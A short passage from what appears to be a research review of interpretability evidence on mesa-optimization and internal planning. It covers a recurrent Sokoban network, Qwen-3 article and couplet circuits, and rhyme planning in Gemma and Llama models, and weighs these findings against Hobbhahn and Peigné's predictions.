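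Hobbhahn and Peigné based their argument on networks that can't repeat a step within a pass, and wrote that it would need rethinking for designs with more recurrence. The Sokoban network, a DRC, is recurrent, and it applies the same simple step repeatedly and abandons routes that fail. It therefore supports their reasoning about why other networks would be messier, even though it looks like a counterexample.

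They also expected language models to use different circuits for different games. None of the studies above tested this on chess and Go, but Hanna and Ameisen found something similar on a smaller scale. Qwen-3 models used separate mechanisms for choosing articles and completing couplets, and could plan in one task without planning in the other.

The evidence is mixed on whether mesa-optimization increases gradually with size. The ability to choose "an" improved steadily across the Qwen-3 models, and even the models that often failed had some of the relevant features. But of the models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large, did not. None of these studies examined a network trained to solve the knapsack problem, the case for which Hobbhahn and Peigné said most precisely what would change their minds.
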